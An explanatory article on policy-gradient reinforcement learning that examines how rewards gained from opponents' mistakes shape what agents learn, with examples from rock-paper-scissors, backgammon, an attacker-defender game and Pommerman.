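# Reward earned from other agents' mistakes, and what it teaches agents trained by interaction

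## How does an agent learn from playing with others?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards rather than being shown the right action. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a reward arrives, often much later. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it will collect more reward in future. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go, poker and video games, and AI companies now use it to train language models that solve mathematical problems, write code and carry out long tasks.

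A learner's surroundings often contain other agents. A chess program has an opponent, a simulated footballer has both opponents and teammates, and a language model may write problems for a second model to solve. Here, "counterpart" means any other agent whose behaviour affects the learner's reward, whether an opponent, a teammate, a model that attempts the learner's tasks, or a person. Counterparts make mistakes, and some of the learner's reward comes from those mistakes rather than from anything it did well. This matters because of what the learning algorithm does with a reward.

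### The policy-gradient update

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each situation, it assigns a probability to every available action. In some chess position, for example, it might give 60% to one move, 30% to a second and the remaining 10% across all the others. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the numbers inside the network, called its parameters. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game from first move to last. Its return is the sum of its rewards. Many games give a reward only at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the return equals that final reward.

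Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The agent plays a whole episode with its current policy, the algorithm records the return, and then it changes the parameters a little according to this rule:

θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ stands for the parameters, α for a small step size, G for the return, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π, makes that action more likely. G − b scales the move, and a negative value reverses its direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as reward-weighted maximum likelihood. In effect, the agent imitates its own past behaviour, giving more weight to episodes with higher returns.

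Here b is the baseline, the reward the agent could have expected anyway. The advantage is the reward received minus the baseline. Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so a win has an advantage of only 0.4 and a loss has one of −1.6. An unexpected loss therefore changes the policy much more than a routine win does.

Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on which action the agent took, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading it as a penalty. The probabilities of all actions must sum to one, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. If all these changes are multiplied by the same constant and averaged over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each, they cancel exactly. Subtracting the baseline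 also makes individual updates vary less around the average. In practice, a second network usually estimates the baseline from the current position. For language models, a common alternative is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, so that an answer is reinforced only if its reward is above that average.

### One win, ten moves

Suppose a learner plays an evenly matched opponent, so the baseline is 0. The learner makes ten moves, all sound except the sixth, which gives away a piece. The opponent doesn't notice, blunders later, and loses. The learner's reward and advantage are both +1, so the algorithm makes all ten moves more likely, including the sixth.

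In a toy version, suppose the policy had been choosing between the bad sixth move and a sound alternative with a probability of 50% each, and the parameter is the log-odds of the bad move. With a step size of 1 (far larger than anyone would use), this single win raises the probability of the bad move from 50% to about 62%. If the opponent had won instead, the update would have lowered it to about 38% and made the nine sound moves less likely too. In Bista's own example, which has no opponent, a robot takes ten actions and reaches its goal. The update reinforces all ten, although one of them may have been harmful and the later ones merely made up for it.

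Learning still works because the errors average out. Suppose the learner wins 40% of the games in which it plays the bad move and 60% of those in which it plays the alternative, so the average returns are −0.2 and +0.2. Each win with the bad move makes that move more likely, but over thousands of games the losses outweigh the wins, and the learner stops playing it. Researchers call the estimate unbiased but high-variance, meaning that it is right on average but unreliable in any one game, so learning from it takes a lot of data.

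An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so a standard refinement is to credit each action only with the rewards that follow it, called the reward-to-go. It makes no difference in this kind of game, where the only reward comes at the end and all ten moves still get the same credit.

A baseline that depends on the position does give the moves different advantages, though in a single game the result can look backwards. Suppose the learner's expected reward drops to −0.6 after it loses the piece. If the opponent then makes a mistake that loses the game, each move the learner made from the losing position has an advantage of 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6, while the blunder that lost the piece has an advantage of 1. Training therefore most strongly reinforces whatever the learner happened to be doing when the opponent made its mistake. This too evens out, but it may take a lot of games.

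Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later reward, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that REINFORCE and the group-based method give the same advantage to every token (a word fragment, which counts as one action). This is crude but works well enough for a short answer. A model working as an agent, however, may take a hundred turns and produce several hundred thousand tokens. If the task fails, one wrong step at turn three receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it.

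### Who is on the other side

The update rule is the same whoever the counterparts are. What varies is where they come from and whether they change.

In the simplest arrangement, the learner trains against an opponent whose policy stays fixed. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem. The opponent becomes part of the environment, and any standard algorithm can learn to do well against it.

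Self-play is training in which the learner plays against itself or an earlier copy of itself. It needs no expert opponent, and the opponent improves as the learner does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sort the basic versions by which copy the learner plays in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest version, the learner always plays its latest copy. In fictitious self-play, it plays a copy drawn at random from all its past versions. Other variants draw only from recent versions or favour those the learner still finds hard to beat. In all of these, the opponents change during training, so a move that beat an earlier copy may lose to a later one.

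Population training replaces the single opponent with a pool of different policies. The pool might hold hand-written programs, agents from separate training runs, or policies trained specifically to beat the ones already in it. Population training overlaps with self-play, because a learner that plays against all its past copies already faces a kind of pool, and Zhang and colleagues treat some pool-building methods as self-play. A narrower definition is more useful, in which a population must include policies that are not just versions of one learner.

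In a fully cooperative task, the agents can share one reward function, so each receives the same reward. If four robots carry a crate to the door and a fifth stands still, all five receive +1. The algorithm must then work out both which moments and which agents contributed to the reward.

### Value, best response and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for how good a policy is against a given opponent and against a worst-case opponent, and rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to illustrate them all. The winner of a round receives +1 and the loser −1, and both receive 0 for a tie. The two rewards always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game.

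The value of the game is the highest average reward a player can guarantee, however well the opponent plays. A player who picks each move with probability one third wins, ties and loses equally often against rock, for an average of 0. The same holds against paper and scissors, and so against any mixture of the three. Nobody can guarantee more than 0, because the opponent could also play this way, so the value is 0. When both players choose this way, they are in the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing alone.

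A best response is the policy that earns the most against one opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 43 programs from old tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. One plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Against it, rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, so it gains 0.4 per round on average. Scissors breaks even and paper loses 0.4, so the best response is to play rock every time.

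*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a policy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against its worst-case opponent. Since the value here is 0, exploitability equals the amount an opponent playing the best response wins.

| Policy | Best response to it | Exploitability, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always paper | 1 |
| 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | Always rock | 0.4 |
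| One third each | Any policy does equally well | 0 |

The best response to the scissors-heavy program is "always rock", which would gain about 400 points against it over 1,000 rounds. But "always rock" is as exploitable as a policy can be, because it would lose every round to an opponent that always played paper. No opponent can exploit a player who chooses each move with probability one third, but that player gains nothing, on average, against either of the weak policies in the table.

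Whether an agent should play an equilibrium strategy or exploit its opponents depends on whom it will meet. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) observes that equilibrium play is not always the goal, since an agent that models a weak opponent and exploits it can earn much more. Lanctot and colleagues want agents to combine a high average return against a mix of opponents with low exploitability, and regard neither measure as sufficient alone.

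Best responses can also be used to build a population. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the pool starts with "always rock", and the best response, "always paper", joins it. The strongest way to play using only those two is to choose paper every time, so "always scissors" is added next. With all three in the pool, the strongest mixture plays each one third of the time. That mixture is the last policy to join, and its exploitability is zero.

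Exploitability can fail to distinguish a strong player from a weak one. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because each loses to some opponent, but the first is plainly the better player. Exploitability is also hard to measure in chess or Go, because nobody can compute an exact best response. Researchers instead freeze the policy they want to test and train a second agent to beat it. The second agent's winnings give only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

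The update rule uses only the return and the baseline. A win is worth +1 whoever caused it. In Pommerman, a video game in which players lay bombs, some opponents blow themselves up, and a learner on the far side of the board then gets the same reward as one that had trapped them. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes credit assignment as "separating skill from luck". An opponent's mistake may be pure luck for the learner, or it may result from a good move that left the opponent with hard choices. The final reward is the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot tell from that reward alone whether the learner played well or the opponent played badly.

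## When does a reward come from the other side's mistake, and when does that mislead the learner?

An analyst who knows perfect play can go back through a finished game and work out how much each player lost through mistakes, which the final reward does not show.

### Accounting for a result move by move

In a two-player zero-sum game with open information, such as chess or backgammon, both players can see the whole position. Each position has a value, which is the average reward the learner would get from there if both players played perfectly. The value of the starting position is called the value of the game.

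A position's value to the learner is calculated assuming best play by both sides. The learner's move can therefore only maintain or lower that value, and the size of any drop is the learner's error. The opponent's move can only maintain or raise it, and the size of any rise is the opponent's error. In games with dice, a roll can move the value either way. Luck is the difference between the value after the roll and the average value over all possible rolls, and it averages zero in the long run.

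Adding up these changes from the first move to the last, all the values in between cancel, leaving only the two ends:

result − starting value = opponent's errors − learner's errors + luck

Zare (2000), in *Fundamental Equation of Luck and Skill*, gives this equation for backgammon. His version combines the two error terms into "net skill", the difference between the players' total errors.

Luck averages out to zero and a learner's own errors can only lower its score, so it can average more than the value of the game only if its opponent makes mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, where the value is 0 and there are no dice, even a perfect player wins only after an opponent's error. The same is true of every win in chess, however brilliant, if chess is a draw with perfect play. The definition of an "earned" reward therefore has to include some rewards that depend on an opponent's mistake, or no win in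 these games would count as earned.

Zare applied the equation to a match between two backgammon programs, Jellyfish and Snowie. Jellyfish won, so the result was +1 from an even start of 0. His estimates of the luck in each roll added up to +0.865 in Jellyfish's favour, including 0.481 from a double six near the end. That left a net skill of +0.135 for Jellyfish. But when he used Snowie's strongest setting to look for errors directly, it found that mistakes had reduced Jellyfish's winning chances by 0.98 percentage points and Snowie's by only 0.17. The two methods therefore give opposite results for who played better. Zare cautions against trusting either, because the luck estimate still contains some noise and Snowie tends to rate moves as good when they resemble its own.

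Even a perfect estimate of luck would show only the difference between the two players' errors. If all errors were equally large, a learner that made three while its opponent made four would get the same net skill as one that made none while its opponent made one.

Reinforcement learning algorithms normally estimate what the learner will earn if everyone keeps playing as they do now, rather than the value under perfect play. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a similar equation for this case. The return equals the average return from the starting position, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effect of everything outside its control (luck). They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary player called nature. If the opponent is part of the environment, its moves count as luck too.

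This changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose an opponent gives away a piece in every game. Each giveaway is an error by the standard of perfect play, but it produces no luck in Pan and Schölkopf's equation because the average return already includes it. A game in which the opponent kept all its pieces would count as bad luck for the learner. Similarly, the learner's own actions can have positive advantages because they are better than its usual ones, even if every one of them is an error by the standard of perfect play.

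### When players hide information

The move-by-move account does not work for games such as poker and rock-paper-scissors. Rock loses to paper, but playing it is not an error in itself, because the player has to choose before seeing the opponent's move.

*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a pair of jacks and raises. Bob calls with a six and a five. He would fold if he could see her cards, but since he can't, calling is reasonable. Two more sixes then appear on the table, and Bob wins a large pot. The paper concludes that Alice outplayed him, partly because she bet less on the last round than most players would have with her hand. Judging each decision as if the cards had been face up would be biased, because players always do better when they can see their opponent's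 cards.

One solution is to compare whole strategies instead of individual moves. For any pair of strategies in a zero-sum game:

average payoff = value of the game − learner's exploitability + opponent's shortfall

The shortfall is how much less the opponent earns than it would by playing a best response to the learner. The equation follows from the definitions. Against a best response, the learner earns the value of the game minus its own exploitability, and any shortfall by the opponent is added to that. Neither exploitability nor shortfall can be negative, so here too the learner can beat the value of the game only if its opponent falls short. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, call the payoff above the value the learner's gain.

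The scissors-heavy program from the rock-paper-scissors tournaments is a good test case. The game's value is 0, so the payoff is the shortfall minus the exploitability.

| Learner's policy | Learner's exploitability | Program's shortfall | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Always scissors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

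The program plays the same way in every row, yet its shortfall ranges from 0 to 1.4. It does badly against a learner that always plays rock, because the program could have won every round with paper. When the learner picks each move a third of the time, no strategy would do better, so the program makes no mistake.

The equation can also be written with the roles swapped. The learner's payoff then equals the value of the game, plus the opponent's exploitability, minus the learner's shortfall from a best response. For "always rock" this is 0 + 0.4 − 0, which is again 0.4. The first version counts the opponent's failure as 1.4 and subtracts 1 because the learner is predictable, while the second counts the opponent's weakness as 0.4 and subtracts nothing because the learner takes full advantage of it. Both are correct, so with hidden information there is no single answer to how much of a reward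 came from the opponent's mistakes.

### A game with a formula for perfect play

Nobody can compute perfect play for chess or Go, but some simpler games have a formula for it. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2018), Raghu, Irpan and colleagues trained agents on one of these, an attacker-defender game that the mathematician Joel Spencer studied.

The board has levels numbered from 0 to K, with pieces on some of them. On each turn the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level K, and the defender wins by destroying them all.

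If the defender chose by tossing a coin, a piece one level from the top would have a 1/2 chance of getting there, a piece two levels away would have a 1/4 chance, and so on. The potential is the sum of these chances over all the pieces. Spencer proved that the defender can always win if the potential is below 1, and the attacker can always win if it is 1 or more.

The potential of the surviving set doubles because each of its pieces has one level fewer to climb. If the total potential is below 1, the defender destroys the set with the higher potential. The other set has less than 0.5, so it stays below 1 after doubling. If the total is 1 or more, the attacker can always split the pieces so that both sets have at least 0.5, and whichever set survives doubles to at least 1.

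Suppose the attacker has a winning position with a potential of about 1.2. An even split would keep the position winning, but the attacker instead splits the pieces into sets with potentials of about 0.9 and 0.3.

| Attacker's split | Set the defender destroys | Next potential | Who can force a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Either | 1.2 | Attacker |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | The 0.9 | 0.6 | Defender |
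| 0.9 and 0.3 | The 0.3 | 1.8 | Attacker |

With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the position was worth −1 to the defender before the bad split and +1 after it, so the attacker's error raised its value to the defender by 2. If the defender destroys the 0.9 and plays perfectly from then on, its result exceeds the starting value by 1 − (−1) = 2, all of it from the attacker's error. If the defender destroys the 0.3 instead, its own error lowers the value by 2 and cancels the gain.

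The defender did nothing to cause the bad split, but it still had to respond correctly. A defender that tossed a coin would have missed the chance half the time. Training that makes the defender more likely to destroy the larger set teaches it the right thing, even though the win depended on the attacker's mistake.

#### Many mistakes, few of them costly

The formula gives the right choice on every turn, so Raghu and colleagues could check each move. They trained a defender by reinforcement learning and saved the positions it encountered. They then used supervised learning to train a second network of the same design on the correct choice for each of those positions. The supervised network chose correctly more often, but the reinforcement learner won more often, and its lead in wins grew with the number of levels.

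The kinds of mistakes they made explain this. If the two sets have potentials of 0.4 and 0.3, the defender should destroy the 0.4. But if it destroys the 0.3, the next potential is only 0.8 and the defender is still winning. Supervised training counts that as a wrong answer, although the defender loses nothing in the move-by-move account. With sets of 0.6 and 0.3, destroying the 0.3 leaves 1.2 and loses the game against a perfect attacker. Raghu and colleagues call a mistake fatal if it turns a won position into a lost one, as this one does. The reinforcement learner made more mistakes overall but fewer fatal ones. It learned which mistakes mattered solely from who had won.

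#### Trouble with a weaker attacker

In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against an attacker that splits the pieces as evenly as possible, which is perfect play from any winning position. They then tested the defenders against a weaker attacker that makes uneven splits, with 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller set. In theory this attacker is easier to beat, but the defenders did worse against it.

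The rules suggest why. These games started at a potential of 0.95, where the defender is winning. If the attacker splits this evenly, each set has 0.475, and destroying either one leaves the potential at 0.95. A lopsided split of 0.665 and 0.285 is easier to judge, but destroying the smaller set leaves 1.33, a losing position. A defender trained only on near-even splits gets little practice at telling unequal sets apart. Some trained defenders even preferred destroying an empty set to destroying one that held a piece, and this happened more often on boards with more levels.

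Training the attacker and defender against each other produced better defenders. In one such run, with 15 levels and a starting potential of 1.1, the learned defender beat the learned attacker. The attacker can always force a win from that start, so the defender could win only when the attacker made a mistake. Yet defenders trained this way coped noticeably better with the lopsided attacker, which they had never met, than defenders trained only against even splits. Raghu and colleagues also used one network for both roles, since both sides need to judge which set has more potential. That defender did significantly better than ones trained against a programmed attacker. Rewards that depend on mistakes can evidently produce a better player than training against perfect play does.

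### Did the learner cause the mistake?

Since nearly all gains depend on errors, it is more useful to ask whether the learner's action made the error more likely. A mistake is provoked if something the learner did made it more likely, and unprovoked if it was equally likely whatever the learner did. The Pommerman player that blows itself up on the far side of the board makes an unprovoked mistake. If the learner had first cornered it, leaving it only one safe square, the mistake would be provoked.

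A player can play perfectly and still try to provoke mistakes. Suppose the attacker in Spencer's game is losing, with a potential of 0.95. If it splits this evenly, the defender can't go wrong. Sets of 0.50 and 0.45 are nearly as even, but if the defender destroys the 0.45, the next potential is 1 and the attacker can win. Neither split counts as a mistake in the move-by-move account, since the attacker is losing anyway, but only the second gives the defender a chance to make a fatal mistake, so an attacker that learns to choose it has learned something useful.

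Classifying a mistake means asking what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by dividing the effect of changing one action into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through changes in their surroundings. In one example, a clinician and an AI assistant unsuccessfully treat a simulated patient with sepsis. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 54% from the change in the patient's condition.

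In a game, the part of an action's effect that passes through the opponent's later moves is what matters for provocation, but it is hard to measure. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same observations and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise, so their method needs extra assumptions. A record of finished games is not enough to show which mistakes the learner provoked. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same position, try a different action many times and count the opponent's errors.

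#### A trap that catches only weak players

Traps are a harder case. Suppose a sound move has an expected reward of 0, while a trap gives +1 if the opponent falls for it and −0.5 if they don't. If weak opponents fall for it 60% of the time, its expected reward against them is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4. If strong opponents fall for it only 5% of the time, its expected reward against them is about −0.43. The trap and the sound move are equally good against an opponent who falls for the trap one time in three.

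A learner that sets a trap causes the opponent's mistake, so even perfect credit assignment would reinforce the trap in training against weak opponents. The learner should use it against them, but not against strong ones. Showing that the learner provoked a mistake is therefore not enough to show that it has learned a generally useful skill. That also depends on which opponents would make the mistake and how much reward the learner loses by trying the trap against the others.

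Milec and colleagues give an extreme example, in which saying "please let me win" makes one particular opponent give up a few moves later. The learner provokes the mistake without giving anything up, but learns nothing about the game. The opposite extreme is a chess player who builds up so many threats that almost any opponent will eventually miss one. Most traps fall in between. Zare's rule is that a player should avoid a hard position only if avoiding it loses less than the errors the player expects to make there. A player can use the same comparison to decide when to steer an opponent into a hard position, though the expected errors depend on the opponent.

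### Why unprovoked mistakes cancel out

On average, unprovoked mistakes do not push the policy in the wrong direction, though they seem more worrying because the learner receives a reward it did nothing to cause.

Suppose the return is X + Y, where X depends on the learner's action and Y is what it gains from unprovoked mistakes. The average of Y, written E[Y], is the same whichever action the learner takes. Its contribution to the expected policy-gradient update is then:

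Σₐ π(a) · E[Y] · ∇ log π(a) = E[Y] · Σₐ ∇π(a) = E[Y] · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a). The changes in the probabilities then sum to zero, just as they do when the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The gift is equally likely after either action, so its two effects cancel once each is weighted by how often the learner takes that action.

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves that if the reward is the sum of a part the agent can influence and a part it cannot, any policy that is best for the first part alone is also best for the total. One of the paper's examples is a mobile phone network, where the reward depends partly on the controller's settings and partly on how many customers are making calls.

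The same conclusion holds in a win-or-lose game, although the rewards do not simply add. An opponent's game-losing mistake gives the learner the full +1, however well or badly the learner was playing. Suppose the opponent makes such a mistake in a fraction q of games, regardless of what the learner does. An action whose average return would otherwise be x then has an average return of q + (1 − q)x. The better of two actions is still better, but the gap between them shrinks to 1 − q times its original size.

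In the earlier toy example, a bad move had an average return of −0.2 and its sound alternative +0.2. If the opponent also throws away half of all games at random, the averages become 0.4 and 0.6. Both averages are now positive, so a learner with a baseline of 0 would, on average, reinforce the bad move when it played it. But it would reinforce the sound move more, and since the two moves' probabilities must sum to 1, the bad move would still become less likely over time.

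One of the argument's two conditions is that the mistake must be worth the same whatever the learner does. In the attacker-defender game, the bad split was worth something only to a defender that destroyed the right set. That part of the reward depends on the learner's action, so it does not and should not cancel.

The other is that "as likely whatever the learner did" has to apply to the whole game. If an opponent makes a losing blunder on 5% of its moves, whatever the position, the chance of at least one blunder is 40% over 10 moves and 87% over 40. The learner cannot change the chance of a blunder on any single move, but it can make one more likely by prolonging the game. So the gradient will reinforce actions that prolong the game, provided they don't expose the learner to too much risk of its own.

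### What can still go wrong

The cancellation argument applies to the average update against the learner's current opponents. But training uses a limited number of games, and the learner may later face different opponents.

#### Noise

In a finite batch of games, rewards from the opponent's mistakes will not be spread evenly across the learner's actions, so some bad moves will coincide with more than their share of those mistakes. Dietterich and colleagues point out that the learner then needs either many more trials to average this out or much smaller learning steps.

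Suppose we want to play each move in the toy example in enough games that the gap between the two moves' average returns is twice its standard error. With average returns of −0.2 and +0.2, this takes about 48 games per move. If the opponent throws away 90% of games at random, the averages become 0.88 and 0.92, and it takes about 950 games per move.

Players' own random choices add noise to rewards, as dice and cards do. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, analysed 150,000 hands of two-player poker against the program DeepStack. For most of the human players, the cards alone explained between 0% and 2% of the variation in profit per hand. Most of the rest came from the players' random choices, such as when to bluff, and from how those choices interacted with the cards.

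Removing the luck of the deal as it arises during a hand can still help a lot, because this also captures some of that interaction. Zinkevich and colleagues replaced the effect of each card with its average effect, given the hand so far. In 70,000 hands of a simpler form of poker, this reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 small bets per hand to 2.1, so a reliable comparison needed less than a fifth as many hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that AIVAT, a later family of methods that also deals with variation from the players' actions, reduced the number of trials by more than a factor of 10. Researchers developed these methods to judge finished agents, but some training methods similarly use baselines that account for what happened later in the game.

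Noise can slow learning, and it can also make a learner settle on the wrong action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested a learner with two actions, one always worth 1 and the other always 0. They set the baseline at −1, so both actions had positive advantages and the learner became more likely to repeat whichever it had just tried. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the learners settled on the worse action. The average update always favored the better action, but a learner that happened to try the worse one a few times in a row soon stopped trying the other, so it never learned that the other was better.

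Something similar could happen if opponents suddenly began to make more mistakes. Rewards would rise before the estimated baseline caught up, and for a while almost everything the learner did would seem better than expected. The experiment offers only weak support for this, because it had no opponent, its baseline was deliberately bad, and it used a variant called the natural policy gradient, which takes larger steps for actions the policy rarely chooses. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward can ensure that this variant reaches the best policy. The paper suggests that such a baseline helps mainly by making the learner slower to commit to an action, and less by reducing variance.

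#### Nothing left to learn from winning

A learner that wins almost every game gets almost no information from its rewards. If it wins whatever it does, every action has the same return and an advantage close to zero. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that if a language model's rewards on a prompt vary little, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero. This also applies to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Optimisers that automatically rescale updates do not solve the problem, because prompts with more varied rewards still dominate the batch.

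An agent can beat a weak opponent almost every time and still be a poor player. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, trained small agents to play the card game Gin Rummy. They report that such an agent beats a random opponent more than 99% of the time. But a rule-based expert kept out of training beat every one of their agents in 70% to 99% of games. More games against the random opponent could hardly have closed that gap, since the agent would have lost fewer than one in a hundred.

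#### The right answer to the wrong opponent

Training finds a policy that does well against the opponents the learner meets, but that policy may be wrong against others, and the cancellation argument doesn't rule this out. The trap is one example, and learning to play "always rock" against the scissors-heavy program is another.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, report a large gap of this kind for a language model. In their hide-and-seek game, each player chooses one of two places. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. Choosing at random guarantees an average of 0. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, in matches of 50 rounds.

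| Opponent | Average score as seeker | Average score as hider |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| A program that models how the other player learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The trained model won most of the available points against the predictable rule, but against GPT-5.4 it did worse than it would have by tossing a coin. Since the value of the game is 0, a loss of 17.5 points per match means the model's exploitability as hider is at least about 17.5, allowing for chance over 20 matches. Xie and colleagues did not run the same tests on the model before this training, so the results do not show how much of the weakness the training caused. They do show that a high score against one opponent is weak evidence of how the model will do against another.

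#### Too little practice

A learner improves only in the situations it meets. If its opponents always lose by move 20, it will rarely play an endgame, and its endgame policy will stay close to where it started. A perfect baseline wouldn't help, because the rewards are already attributed correctly and the learner simply has too few endgames to learn from. The problem also occurs with strong opponents, as it did for the defenders that had trained on even splits.

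In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a small language model play six games, including Connect Four and a simple form of poker, against opponents ranging from a random player to a strong search program. They counted the distinct actions the model produced and then trained it on those games. The model produced fewer distinct actions against both very weak and very strong opponents, and it improved most when it had played against itself.

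They suggest that a large difference in skill makes games predictable, with the stronger side repeatedly winning in the same way. The model's win rate of about 5% against the strongest search program fits this explanation, but its 57% win rate against the random player fits less well. Copying existing examples to enlarge or rebalance the data made the trained model worse, which suggests the problem was a lack of variety and not simply a lack of data.

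Epstein (1994) had reached a similar view in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*. She found that random choices were an unreliable way to add variety to training, and that a program directing its own training could overlook important situations. She recommended practice against opponents of many skill levels.

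## What do agents learn from opponents with a recurring weakness?

A learner can build its whole policy around a kind of mistake that its opponent keeps making. This happened in the bomb-laying game Pommerman. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) describe training a team for a Pommerman competition. They called a win from an opponent's accidental suicide a "false positive" reward and changed the training opponents to get rid of it.

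### Why Pommerman players blow themselves up

Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced the game *Pommerman* as a testbed for agents that have to compete and cooperate. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, and in the team version those in opposite corners are partners. On each step, a player moves one square, stays put or lays a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and sends flames along its row and column, killing any player they reach, including the one who laid it. Wooden walls separate the players at the start, so somebody has to bomb a way through. A team wins when both opponents are dead. If both teams still have a living player after 800 steps, the game is a draw. Agents receive a reward only when the game ends.

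Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, calculated how likely a beginner that moves at random is to kill itself with a bomb. They assumed a typical starting board on which each player had just laid a bomb and then moved at random until the explosion. The four players' chances of killing themselves were 0.39, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.38.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a player may need eight bombs to reach an opponent. With a 40% risk of death from each bomb, the chance of surviving all eight is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. Even on an empty board, the best case, random movement is fatal 16% of the time. In a long corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (about two million) possible sequences of moves leads to safety.

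A learner's first bombs tend to kill it, and Resnick and colleagues warn that an agent may learn never to lay one. Opponents that are still learning make the same mistake, so a team often wins because the other team has killed itself. When the learner did nothing to cause those deaths, the reward mostly cancels out of the average update but still adds noise. Updates are already noisy because each game gives only one reward, after as many as 800 steps.

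### Beating SimpleAgent without a bomb

The Pommerman software comes with an opponent called SimpleAgent, which follows hand-written rules for finding its way, collecting power-ups and bombing nearby enemies. Gao and colleagues found it easy to train a neural network that beats SimpleAgent without ever laying a bomb. The trained agent stands diagonally next to SimpleAgent and blocks its escape from its own bomb, which then kills it.

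The block provokes the fatal mistake only because SimpleAgent follows particular rules for approaching enemies and laying bombs. *Skynet* reports, without giving figures, that the learned policy failed against other types of opponent. In Spencer's attacker-defender game, the defenders trained only against even splits had also adapted too closely to one opponent, although that opponent played perfectly.

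### Opponents that never lay bombs

To avoid both problems, Gao and colleagues trained their own team against opponents that could not kill themselves. In the first stage, the opponents stood still while the learners practised approaching them, laying a bomb and getting away. In the second stage, the opponents moved at random but never laid bombs. A filter removed any move that would take them into flames or a position with no escape, so when one died, the learner's team had killed it.

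The learners used a similar filter, so they did not have to die to learn which moves were suicidal. They also received small rewards for exploring and collecting power-ups, and 0.5 for each opponent's death.

The learners won about 70% of games against the motionless opponents. Against those that moved but never bombed, their win rate never reached 20%, and almost all the other games were draws. A draw earned nothing at the end of the game, and Gao and colleagues think this is part of why learning was slow. They had made the reward for winning more reliable, but it had also become rare. Opponents without bombs also never threaten the learner, so it gets no practice at escaping an enemy's attack.

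The team entered the 2018 competition after 955 rounds of this training, or roughly 115,000 games, and placed second among the learning agents. It won about 70% of games against a team of SimpleAgents. Gao and colleagues then changed one of SimpleAgent's rules, so that it laid a bomb only when the bomb was certain to kill an opponent. The trained team won only about 10% of games against a team of these CautiousAgents. Many of the other games were draws, and in some the CautiousAgents killed their opponents.

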